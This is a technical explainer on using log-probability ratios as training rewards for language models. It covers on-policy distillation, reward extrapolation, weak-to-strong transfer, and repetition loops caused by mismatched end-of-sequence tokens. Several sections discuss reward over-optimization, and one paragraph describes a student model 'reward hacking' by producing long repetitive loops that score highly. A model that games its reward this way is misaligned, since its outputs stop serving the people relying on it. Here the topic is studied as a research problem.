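5. Training makes tokens with more credit more likely.

The third step prevents some over-optimization of the reward, because the reward model keeps training on the solutions it is about to score. The final mark is also used directly in training, so the log-ratio isn't the only source of a solution's reward.

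Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved the average score on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. (An early results table by Cui and colleagues gives a rise of 16.7 points, from 32.2 to 48.9.) The final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. Qwen's developers had tuned that model with 2.5 million demonstrations and a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model, while Cui and colleagues used 230,000 demonstrations and no separate data for the reward model. These gains don't measure the log-ratio's own contribution, because they include whatever the right-or-wrong marks would have achieved alone.

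The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that adding up step rewards also adds up the reward model's errors, and that a model can learn to produce steps that score too highly. A method called PURE therefore gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's reward and gives later steps nothing, so a solution can't make up for a bad step by adding many good ones.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents that take a series of actions. It trains the log-ratio on pairs of attempts with a DPO-type loss, because PRIME applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. The reference model is the agent's policy before the current update.

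### On-policy distillation as reinforcement learning

A teacher model can score every token without correctness labels. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates an answer and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. Training reduces KL(student ‖ teacher), so the student's output becomes more like the teacher's. The student learns from its own text, including mistakes it would not encounter if it trained only on the teacher's answers.

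Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is a form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Adding and subtracting a reference model's log-probability gives

−KL(student ‖ teacher) = average [ log teacher(y) − log ref(y) ] − KL(student ‖ ref),

where the average is over the student's answers. The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and the log-ratio of the teacher to the reference model as the reward.

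The reference model can be any model, because its log-probability cancels. Good results from ordinary on-policy distillation therefore show that the teacher was worth copying, but they aren't evidence that a log-ratio is a good reward.

Yang and colleagues then give the reward a weight, λ:

objective = λ × average [ log teacher(y) − log ref(y) ] − KL(student ‖ ref).

For any λ other than 1, the reference model no longer cancels. The best student for this objective satisfies

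log student(y) = log teacher(y) + (λ − 1) × [ log teacher(y) − log ref(y) ] − log Z.

With λ = 1, the student copies the teacher, and with λ between 0 and 1, it falls between the reference model and the teacher. With λ above 1, it exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference model. Auditors use the same formula to amplify rare behaviour, with λ − 1 as the strength, but here training builds the amplification into the student's weights.

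If the teacher maximizes some reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, the new student maximizes the same reward minus a KL penalty with weight β/λ. In the three-answer example, λ = 1.25 raises the probability of the best answer from 53% to 61%. A λ above 1 therefore optimizes the student more strongly for the teacher's training reward, including where that reward is wrong.

### Results beyond the teacher

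Yang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on code, rewarding correct answers. They used each as a teacher for the original model, which also served as the reference. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
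| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, while the student reached 48.0% after 50 steps of distillation. A single student trained on both teachers with λ = 1.25 also outscored each teacher in that teacher's subject, with 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on code.

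The method also helped when the teacher was much larger. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, λ = 1.25 raised a 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 42.6% to 45.3%, still below the teacher's 59.7%. The reference model in that test was the untrained student, so the log-ratio reflected both the teacher's training and its greater size. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, Yang and colleagues instead subtracted the log-probability of the teacher's own earlier checkpoint, and the results improved. This is consistent with the derivation of the implicit reward, in which the reference is the model from which training began.

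With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to tokens with excessively high log-ratios. They also found that answers grew longer as λ rose above 1, and suggest that the length bias of implicit rewards may be the cause.

A sum over tokens can't be the direct cause here, because in practice the method updates each token using only the log-probabilities at that token. A token gets no credit for positive terms that might follow it. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning had already lengthened the teacher's answers. The student's answers grew steadily towards the teacher's length as λ rose from 0 to 1, and higher values may just continue the trend.

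Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, got much worse results from the same method. They tested four models, each with a teacher made by training that model with reinforcement learning. They averaged accuracy on three sets of competition problems over three training runs.

| Model | Before distillation | Teacher | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
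| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

No student reached its teacher's score with λ = 1.25. But ordinary distillation also made three of the four students worse, so extrapolation can't be the only problem. Training length may explain part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and when they tried several values of λ on R1-Distill-1.5B, the runs at 1.25 and 1.5 peaked by step 150 and then declined. At λ = 2, answers grew to 8,700 tokens and the score for correct formatting was 64%, compared with 92% at λ = 0.5.

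Li and colleagues blame noise, because the method estimates each update from the single token the student sampled, and extrapolation adds a second noisy term whose variance grows with (λ − 1)². In their measurements, the total variance was 12.6 times as high at λ = 2 as at λ = 1. Their alternative extrapolates the models' internal states, which avoids estimating updates from sampled tokens. Students trained this way scored slightly above their teachers on average for all four models, though for three of them the margin was within the variation between training runs.

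### Learning from a weaker model

A strong student has little to gain from copying a weak teacher, but it might still learn from how training changed that teacher. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run reinforcement learning on a small model, where it is cheap, and use the resulting log-ratio to train a larger one:

objective = average [ log small after(y) − log small before(y) ] − α × KL(student ‖ student at the start).

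"Before" and "after" refer to the small model's reinforcement learning. The KL penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point, since the small model may be worse. The best student for this objective has probabilities proportional to

student at the start(y) × [ small after(y) / small before(y) ]^(1/α).

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning apply the same formula, token by token, while a model generates text. In the method described here, the student learns the change during training, so it no longer needs the small models afterward.

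Suppose the next token in a solution should be 7, and the only alternative is 5. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 1.

| Next token | Small, before | Small, after | Log-ratio | Student at the start | Copying the small model | Using its log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

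After training, the small model still gives the wrong token a higher probability than the correct one, so training the student to copy it would make the student's answer wrong. But training raised the small model's probability for the correct token, so training the student on the small model's log-ratio improves the student slightly.

The student generates part of a solution, and at each position the method takes the student's most likely tokens as candidates and computes the small models' log-ratio for each one. Training raises the probability of candidates with positive log-ratios and lowers that of candidates with negative ones, in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. Scoring several candidates is less noisy than scoring only the token the student generated. Restricting the candidates to likely tokens works much like the cutoff in contrastive decoding.

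Feng and colleagues' main small model was R1-Distill-1.5B, which becomes JustRL-1.5B after reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 36.8 |
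| Qwen3-1.7B after transfer | 58.3 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B after transfer | 63.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after transfer | 77.6 | 68.8 |

Qwen3-1.7B had the largest gain on AIME 2024, 10 points, but it started 3 points below the trained small model, so this isn't strictly a case of a weak model improving a stronger one. The other two students started above the small model and still improved. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same small model lowered R1-Distill-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to roughly 50%. These results are the best evidence so far that a log-ratio can contain useful information that the fine-tuned model's own probabilities don't.

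The log-ratio of a second small model, trained on different data with a different method, produced similar gains of 10.7 points on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.9 for R1-Distill-7B. Feng and colleagues also trained the same student on the two log-ratios in turn and reported that the gains accumulated.

The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with at least a week on 32 A100s for direct reinforcement learning to reach a similar result, but the four hours don't include training the small model. In their full comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore took about half as long as training the larger model directly. For the same number of reinforcement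 learning steps, the transfer also made the 7-billion-parameter model more accurate than direct training did.

All of these tests are in mathematics, where the small model's reward came from checking answers. The log-ratio therefore carries information about correctness from those checks. The experiments don't show whether a log-ratio learned from people's preferences, or from demonstrations alone, would transfer as well.

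### When a higher reward stops helping

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied over-optimization of log-ratios in DPO-type training in 2024, and Li and colleagues cite their work as evidence that log-ratio rewards are prone to it. Unlike DPO, on-policy distillation scores the student's new answers at every step, so the student can move directly towards text where the log-ratio reward is wrong.

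Feng and colleagues varied how much of each solution the student wrote during training. After 40 steps, accuracy on the two AIME sets was 48.8% with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens and 45.6% with solutions of up to 6,000. They then measured the small models' log-ratio on the tokens that each trained student considered likely, across a fixed set of long solutions. The total was higher for the student trained on up to 6,000 tokens, so it had moved further in the direction of the reward even though it was less accurate.

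They suggest that late in a long solution, the small models are processing text very unlike anything they would generate, so the log-ratio can be large but unreliable. Training on only the first 2,000 tokens avoids most of that text, and the student's behaviour still changed well beyond those tokens.

The strength of the KL penalty, α, matters for a similar reason. If α is too high, the student can't follow the log-ratio. If it is too low, the student can drift into text that both small models consider very unlikely, where their ratio is little guide to quality. When Feng and colleagues tried several fixed values, the best one depended on which small models and student they used. A larger reward sometimes came with the best accuracy and sometimes with worse accuracy, so they couldn't use the reward alone to decide when to stop.

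The right α is hard to choose in advance because the scale of the log-ratio depends on the β used to train the small model, which is usually unknown. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training:

- if the average log-ratio over the student's candidate tokens is positive, multiply α by 1.01;
- if it is negative, multiply α by 0.99;
- keep α between 0.5 and 2.5.

From a starting value of 1, α needs about 90 steps in the same direction to reach its upper limit.

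The average log-ratio is positive when the student's writing is closer to the small model after reinforcement learning than to the same model before it. If we ignore the restriction to likely tokens, this rule therefore strengthens the penalty whenever the student is closer to the "after" model and weakens it whenever the student is closer to the "before" model. In the experiments, the average reward settled near zero.

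The most successful use of a log-ratio as a training reward includes a mechanism that keeps the student from maximizing it. When the log-ratio averages zero, it can still indicate which of several candidate tokens is better, and training pushes the student less toward text on which the two small models disagree strongly. But the rule doesn't take into account whether the answers are correct, and an average of zero has no special connection to accuracy.

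### Weighting each token separately

A single λ or α applies to every token, including those with extreme log-ratios. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, give each token its own λ:

λ(token) = 1 + γ × q(token), where q(token) = e^(−δ/τ), δ = e^x − x − 1, and x = log teacher(token) − log student(token).

The weight q is 1 when the student and the teacher give the token the same probability, and it falls towards 0 as the difference between their probabilities grows. When q is near 0, the student copies the teacher without going further. Because τ is only 0.007, even small differences lower q sharply. If the teacher's probability is 10.5% higher than the student's, q is 0.48, and if it is 35% higher, q is below 0.001.

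The other factor, γ, is the same for a whole batch of answers and lies between 0 and 1. It rises when more of the total log-ratio comes from tokens on which the two models agree, and falls when the remaining log-ratios are large.

REOPD used the same kind of Qwen3-4B student and teachers as Yang and colleagues. On mathematics, it scored 47.66%, compared with 47.47% for a fixed λ of 1.25 and 46.28% for ordinary distillation. The lead over the fixed λ is about seven correct answers out of 3,840. On code, REOPD scored 63.45%, compared with 61.72% for λ = 1.25 and 63.60% for λ = 1.5. Its main benefit is that a developer doesn't have to search for the best λ in each subject. The experiment doesn't show that extreme log-ratios reduced accuracy much at a well-chosen λ.

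The weight q also measures agreement rather than correctness, so if the student and teacher agree on a wrong token, REOPD still allows the full extrapolation.

### Limiting the distance from the teacher

Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, limit how far the student's target can move from the teacher at each position. They build the target from the teacher's 16 most likely tokens:

target(token) = teacher(token) × e^(b × d(token)) / Z.

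The direction d combines two log-ratios, one between the teacher and its earlier checkpoint and one between the teacher and the untrained student. At each position, the log-ratio for the pair that differs less overall gets more weight. The strength b is the largest value, up to 19, that keeps KL(target ‖ teacher) below a limit ε, usually 1.

The limit is necessary because b can be so high. With λ = 1.25, the equivalent strength is 0.25, and a log-ratio of 1 multiplies a token's probability by about 1.3 before rescaling. With a strength of 19, it would multiply the probability by about 180 million. Fang and colleagues prove that a group of tokens with a total teacher probability of ρ can receive at most

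(ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

in the target. For tokens with a combined probability of one in a million, this is about 12%. That is a loose limit, but a fixed strength has no such limit at all. They show that it can give most of the probability to very rare tokens even when the errors in the log-ratio are tiny on average, because those tokens hardly count in the average.

Training then minimizes KL(target ‖ student), whereas ordinary on-policy distillation minimizes KL(student ‖ target). A token that is likely under the target but very unlikely under the student still strongly affects this loss, so the student can learn to use it.

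The table shows average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition. All models are from the Qwen3 family, and the students are base models.

| Method | 8B teacher, 4B student | 4B teacher, 1.7B student | 30B teacher, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.6 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 27.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| Fixed λ of 1.25 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 |
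| Feng and colleagues' method | 34.1 | 18.3 | 44.5 |
| D²-OPD | 47.2 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| Teacher | 77.8 | 34.7 | 78.4 |

D²-OPD did best in all three cases, but its students still scored far below their teachers. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. In the third case, Fang and colleagues had no earlier checkpoint of the teacher, so they used the untrained student as the reference for every method. A fixed λ of 1.25 did worse than ordinary distillation in that case.

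They also tested D²-OPD with parts removed in the first case. Removing extrapolation lowered the score from 47.2% to 34.2%, while removing the limit ε lowered it only to 43.3%. Removing both the limit and the cap of 19 on b, which let b reach 10,000, lowered it to 42.7%. That is much better than the score without extrapolation, even though the target often puts nearly all its probability on a single token when b is that large.

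The restriction to 16 tokens probably explains why this did so little damage, because it excludes most of the tokens with the least reliable log-ratios before the limit applies. In the third case, loosening the limit raised scores from 43.2% at ε = 1 to 48.5% at ε = 16. The evidence for extrapolating among plausible tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular limit on distance.

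Extrapolation also didn't always lengthen answers. D²-OPD and the method from Feng et al. produced some of the shorter answers in all three cases. The fixed λ generally produced much longer ones, and in the second and third cases several methods came close to the 31,744-token limit. Fang et al. suggest that a fixed λ may give too much weight to rare tokens that prolong or repeat the reasoning, but they didn't measure repetition.

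## Repetition under log-probability rewards

Language models sometimes repeat a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph until they reach the length limit. Rewarding likelihood alone encourages this, as the experiment with a likelihood bonus showed. A log-ratio subtracts a second model's log-probability, and the second model usually assigns high probability to the repeated text too, so much of the reward for repetition should cancel. The remainder can be positive or negative, depending on the two models. The most relevant experiments used on-policy distillation, and in several of them the student got stuck in loops.

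### Why a repeated phrase becomes more likely

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues reported that language models assign a higher probability to a phrase each time it is repeated.

Some of this behaviour is good prediction. Song choruses, log files and legal boilerplate repeat themselves, so a text that has already repeated a sentence three times is unusually likely to repeat it again. Suppose that one text in 1,000 is repetitive. In repetitive text, a sentence follows itself 95% of the time, and in ordinary text it does so 1% of the time. A model that weighs the two possibilities by Bayes' rule would make these predictions:

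| Repetitions so far | Probability that the text is repetitive | Probability of another repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.949 |

After three repetitions, another one is almost certain, whether or not the sentence was worth repeating.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, measured how real models respond to repetition. They took loops from a student's answers, built prefixes containing different numbers of repetitions, and compared the student's and a teacher's predictions for the same following tokens. After 16 repetitions, the KL divergence between the two models fell by a factor of 63. The teacher's predictions also became more certain, so the models were converging on the same continuation.

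### What a log-ratio does with a loop

A loop's effect on the log-ratio depends on which model finds it more predictable. Here are three invented cases, each with a loop of 200 tokens:

| Case | Fine-tuned probability per token | Reference probability per token | Log-ratio per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model more certain | 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.095 | +19.1 |
| Both nearly certain | 0.999 | 0.998 | +0.001 | +0.2 |
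| Reference model more certain | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.095 | −19.1 |

The first loop's total log-ratio is nearly four times that of the whole answer "It is Paris". The second loop's is close to zero, and the third's is negative and as large in magnitude as the first's.

The fine-tuned model's probability for a token can't exceed one, so the token's log-ratio can't exceed the negative log of the base model's probability. If the base model assigns the next repeated token a probability of 0.90, that token can add at most 0.105 to the reward. At 0.999, it can add at most 0.001. A long loop can therefore receive a large reward only if the base model's probabilities for the repeated tokens stay somewhat below one. The amount a token can subtract has no such limit. For example, a repeated token subtracts 0.69 if the fine-tuned model assigns it a probability of 0.5 and the base model assigns it 0.999.

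The effect also depends on whether the score is a sum or an average. A loop to which both models assign high probability leaves the sum almost unchanged but pulls the average towards zero. If 100 ordinary tokens average +0.5, adding 100 loop tokens with log-ratios of zero lowers the average to +0.25. If the ordinary tokens average −0.5, the same loop raises the average to −0.25, so a loop can improve the score even when both models assign it the same probability.

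Summing the reward over tokens can favour repetition even when each repeated token scores less than an ordinary one. In the contrastive decoding experiments, human text scored 0.62 per token and repetitive text scored 0.21. At those rates, 300 tokens of repetition would total 63, slightly more than the 62 for 100 tokens of human text.

### Sudden loops during distillation

In on-policy distillation, a token's score, or advantage, is

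log teacher(token) − log student(token).

The student both writes the text and supplies the log-probability that the method subtracts, so the score changes as the student learns.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD* (on-policy distillation), trained student models this way on 13,000 mathematics problems. They paired Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the teacher DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with that teacher and, separately, with OpenThinker3-7B. They counted an answer as repetitive if ordinary file compression shrank its last 10,000 characters by more than a factor of ten.

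At first, accuracy rose and very few answers were repetitive, although about half of the smaller student's training answers and 23% of the larger one's already hit the length limit. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly every answer began to hit the limit, and the share of repetitive answers jumped from almost zero to between 30% and 60%. Accuracy on held-out problems fell at the same time. This happened with all three pairs.

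When the answers lengthened, both models' log-probabilities rose, and the teacher's rose more. Luo and colleagues also found that repeated tokens had higher advantages than other tokens throughout training. These tokens were rare early on and had little effect, but after the collapse they made up roughly 30% of the text, with an average advantage about 4 to 9 times that of the rest. Luo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which repetition scores highly, training makes it more common, and repeated tokens then account for more of the next update.

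The ratio of 4 to 9 is hard to interpret because repeated tokens and other tokens can't both have positive average advantages, at least if the text comes from exactly the student being scored. In that case, the overall average equals −KL(student ‖ teacher), which can't be positive. The rise in the overall average is easier to understand, since a rise towards zero means that the KL divergence is falling, as Yu and colleagues measured inside loops.

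The expected update depends on how the advantages of the possible next tokens at a position differ, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. Agreement between the teacher and the student therefore doesn't by itself make the student more likely to repeat. If the teacher gives another repetition a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.90, training makes the student more likely to repeat. Once both give it 0.99, training does almost nothing to strengthen or correct the loop.

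### Stable-OPD

To prevent the collapse, Luo and colleagues made two changes, which they call Stable-OPD. They added a KL penalty for moving away from the initial student, and they mixed complete, correct solutions into every training batch, with an ordinary fine-tuning loss on those solutions. With OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, the average accuracy in percent over six mathematics benchmarks was:

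| Training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 30.1 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 28.9 | 43.8 |
| Stable-OPD | 36.1 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline improvement of 7.2% is the smaller student's gain in percentage points. The larger student gained 3.8.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the added solutions. In a test on the smaller student with the DeepSeek teacher, ordinary distillation scored 28.0%, the KL penalty raised this to 29.7%, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. The solutions give the student examples of answers that end properly, but the student also learns mathematics from them, so the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how much damage repetition had done.

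The training curves give better evidence about repetition. With Stable-OPD and the OpenThinker teacher, the smaller student's repetition rate stayed near zero. With the DeepSeek teacher, repetition and truncation rose slightly near the end of training, but much later and by much less than under ordinary distillation.

### A teacher that continues the loop

Yu and colleagues found the same kind of collapse with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. One loop repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

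They then tested whether the teacher would leave a loop that the student had started. They took answers in which at least 30% of the tokens were repetitive, cut each one 200 tokens after the loop began, and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. In 93% of cases, at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's continuation had already appeared in the last part of the student's text.

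In this test, the teacher always generated its most likely token, which makes loops last longer than they would under random sampling. If the teacher gave each repeated token a probability of 0.99, for example, it would never leave the loop this way, but under random sampling it would have about an 8% chance of staying in the loop for 256 tokens. The test shows that another repetition is usually the teacher's most likely continuation, which matters for the score, but the teacher might still leave many of these loops when sampling.

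Yu and colleagues call the problem "degenerate agreement" because the two models agree on almost every token of a useless answer. To test how much a student can learn from agreement, they trained one version only on the 60% of positions where the student's and teacher's probabilities for the sampled token were closest. Its average accuracy rose from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training only on the 20% of positions where the student most overestimated the token's probability raised accuracy to 14.6%, but answers averaged 29,700 tokens, compared with 22,400 under ordinary distillation.

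The full method, TIDE, treats two kinds of disagreement between student and teacher separately. When the student gives a sampled token far more probability than the teacher does, the ordinary log-ratio can be extremely negative, so TIDE replaces it with a penalty that never goes below −2. When the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likeliest tokens, TIDE trains it on those tokens whether or not it sampled them. Average accuracy rose to 20.3%, and average length fell from 22,395 tokens under ordinary distillation to 7,294. The share of answers with no clearly marked final result fell from 65.5% to 5.4%.

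Ordinary distillation can also shorten answers. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and its reinforcement-trained version, JustRL-1.5B, as the teacher. The average answer length fell from 12,543 tokens to 7,657, and accuracy rose from 37.1% to 45.7%.

### High scores for loops before training

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful pair like this one with a pair that collapsed, using competition problems from AIME:

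| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average length in tokens | Hit the length limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, after | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |
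| Its teacher, Qwen3-4B | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The loss fell smoothly in both runs, so it gave no warning of the collapse. The collapsed student's accuracy even rose a little.

Cui and colleagues then sampled answers from each student before training, ranked them by average advantage per token, and divided them into ten equal groups. With the successful pair, higher-scoring answers were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With the Qwen3 pair, the highest-scoring answers were the longest and most repetitive, and almost none were correct. The teacher in that pair, Qwen3-4B, produced no severely repetitive answers itself in the test, so a teacher's own answers can be a poor guide to how well it scores a student's.

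Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that training raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. But the ranking could arise even if the teacher gave loops no more probability than the student did. Because the student generated the answers, its ordinary text has an average advantage below zero. A loop to which both models assign high probability has an average close to zero, so ranking by the average would put the loop near the top.

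Ignoring every answer that reached the length limit reversed the collapse and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of the sampled answers still contributed to training. This change added 0.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.6 points with a 30-billion-parameter one. Starting from a student already fine-tuned on demonstrations prevented the collapse. Accuracy was then 16.4%, partly because this student was better to begin with.

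### Two ways to end an answer

A simpler problem, mismatched stop tokens, may explain many of these long answers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that base models and chat models often use different end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens. Qwen3's base models end a text with an end-of-document token, while its chat models usually end an answer with an end-of-message token.

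On-policy distillation treats these markers as unrelated tokens. Suppose the student and the teacher would both stop at the same point. In the table below, the student's probabilities are close to those Yang and colleagues measured early in training, and the teacher's are invented.

| Way to stop | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-document marker | 0.80 | 0.001 | −6.7 |
| End-of-message marker | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.90 | +25.2 |
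| Either marker | 0.80 | 0.901 | +0.1 |

The student nearly always stops with its own end marker, which receives a severe penalty. The teacher's end marker would earn a very large reward, but the student samples it only about once in 100 billion attempts. Training therefore teaches the student to avoid the marker it normally uses to stop. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the student's probability for its own end marker fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. Many answers reached the correct result early and then continued with redundant or repetitive text.

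Changing the generation software to end an answer at either marker didn't help, because the student still almost never produced the teacher's marker and still received a penalty for its own. Adding the probabilities of the two markers and treating them as a single action, as in the last row of the table, brought Qwen3's answers close to the teacher's usual length. Two other corrections to the probabilities worked about as well.

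The combined action also greatly shortened answers from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 students, though Llama's remained noticeably longer than its teacher's. The problem can be hard to spot. For example, the settings for Gemma's base and chat models list the same end markers, but in practice the two models tend to use different ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from several stages of training. Students from the later stages already used the teacher's end marker fairly often, and they kept ending their answers under ordinary distillation. A student taken from the end of pretraining learned the teacher's marker, but later in the run it stopped ending its answers again, and nearly all of them reached the length limit. The same late collapse occurred, more gradually, when the two markers counted as one action, so a mismatch between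 markers can't explain it.

Even with the combined action, answers usually got longer at first. Yang and colleagues suggest one contributing cause. Each additional token can add to an answer's total KL divergence from the teacher, so stopping avoids further divergence. Token-by-token updates don't count this later divergence, which makes continuing look better than it should.

### A teacher that writes much longer answers

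Some of the growth in a student's response length comes from imitating a teacher that writes long responses. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei et al., 2026) used a teacher called SU-01, which can reason for more than 100,000 tokens about a difficult olympiad problem. The main students were limited to 32,000 tokens during training, so a student that copied the teacher's habits would often reach the limit before finishing.

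With ordinary distillation, the student model Intern-S2-Preview improved modestly, but its answers became longer, more repetitive and more likely to reach the length limit. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the same problem with length, and its accuracy fell. In one case, a student found the correct answer and then repeated the same self-check 972 times.

He et al. first removed the teacher's signal from the markers that end the reasoning and the answer, so that training no longer directly penalized stopping. This reduced the instability, but the share of answers hitting the limit still rose sharply later in training. They then tried a KL penalty for moving away from the initial student, which brought that share almost to zero. Either change alone raised Intern-S2-Preview's score on a benchmark of mathematical proofs from 21.7% to about 38%. Together they raised it to 44.5%, close to the teacher's 45.0%.

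The penalty had a weight of 0.5. Cui and colleagues also used a KL penalty in the run that collapsed, but with a weight of only 0.001. The weights aren't directly comparable because the two training setups differ in other ways, but that run shows that including a penalty isn't enough to prevent collapse.

### Which cause fits which result

The mismatch between end markers is a strong candidate explanation for the repetition in the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Cui and colleagues used the same student and teacher as Yang and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues used the same student with a larger teacher from the same family. One would also expect a sentence like "I hope it is correct" from a model that has finished its answer but can't stop.

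The successful remedies fit this explanation too. Fine-tuning on demonstrations before distillation can teach the student the chat model's end marker. TIDE limits the penalty on the student's own marker and trains the student directly on the teacher's most likely tokens, which would include the teacher's marker wherever the teacher is likely to end its response.

The student recovered when Cui and colleagues ignored answers that hit the length limit. This result fits less well with the idea that training penalized the student's end marker, because the student had ended all the remaining answers itself and the penalty should have continued in them. The recovery suggests that the long, repetitive answers did much to sustain the collapse.

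The collapse that Luo and colleagues observed probably has a different cause. They fine-tuned their students on 33,000 solutions before distillation, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models in that study didn't have the same mismatch in their listed markers. The timing also differs, because a mismatch should discourage stopping from the first training step, but these students improved for a while and then collapsed within about 30 steps. K2-Horizon's late collapse looks similar, but nobody has established that it has the same cause.

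The causes can also act one after another. A student that can't stop after finishing its answer has to keep writing with little left to add, so it is likely to repeat itself. Once it does, the teacher's predictions converge on the student's and provide almost no correction. The marker mismatch could therefore start a loop that the agreement between the models then sustains. In *SimpleOPD*, the teacher's very long answers could start the loop instead.

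### From teacher and student to fine-tuned and base

All of these experiments subtract the student's log-probability from the teacher's. A reward based on fine-tuning instead subtracts a fixed base model's log-probability from a fixed fine-tuned model's, which changes the results in several ways.

The first difference is which model generates the text. In on-policy distillation, it is the model whose log-probability is subtracted, so ordinary text scores below zero on average, and a loop that scores zero beats it. When a log-ratio ranks the fine-tuned model's own answers, ordinary text scores above zero on average, as the section on length explained. A loop to which both models give high probability then scores lower than ordinary text of the same length. The ranking that Cui and colleagues found could therefore reverse.

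The mismatch in end markers that discourages stopping in distillation could strongly encourage it here. Suppose a fine-tuned Qwen3 model gives the end-of-message marker a probability of 0.90 and the base model gives it 10⁻¹¹. An answer that ends with this marker gains 25.2 from that one token, more than the 200-token loop gained in the earlier example. An answer that repeats itself until it hits the length limit does not get this bonus. The mismatch would also make the score depend heavily on the base model's unreliable probability for a very rare token. Adding the probabilities of all the end markers before computing the log-ratio would avoid this.

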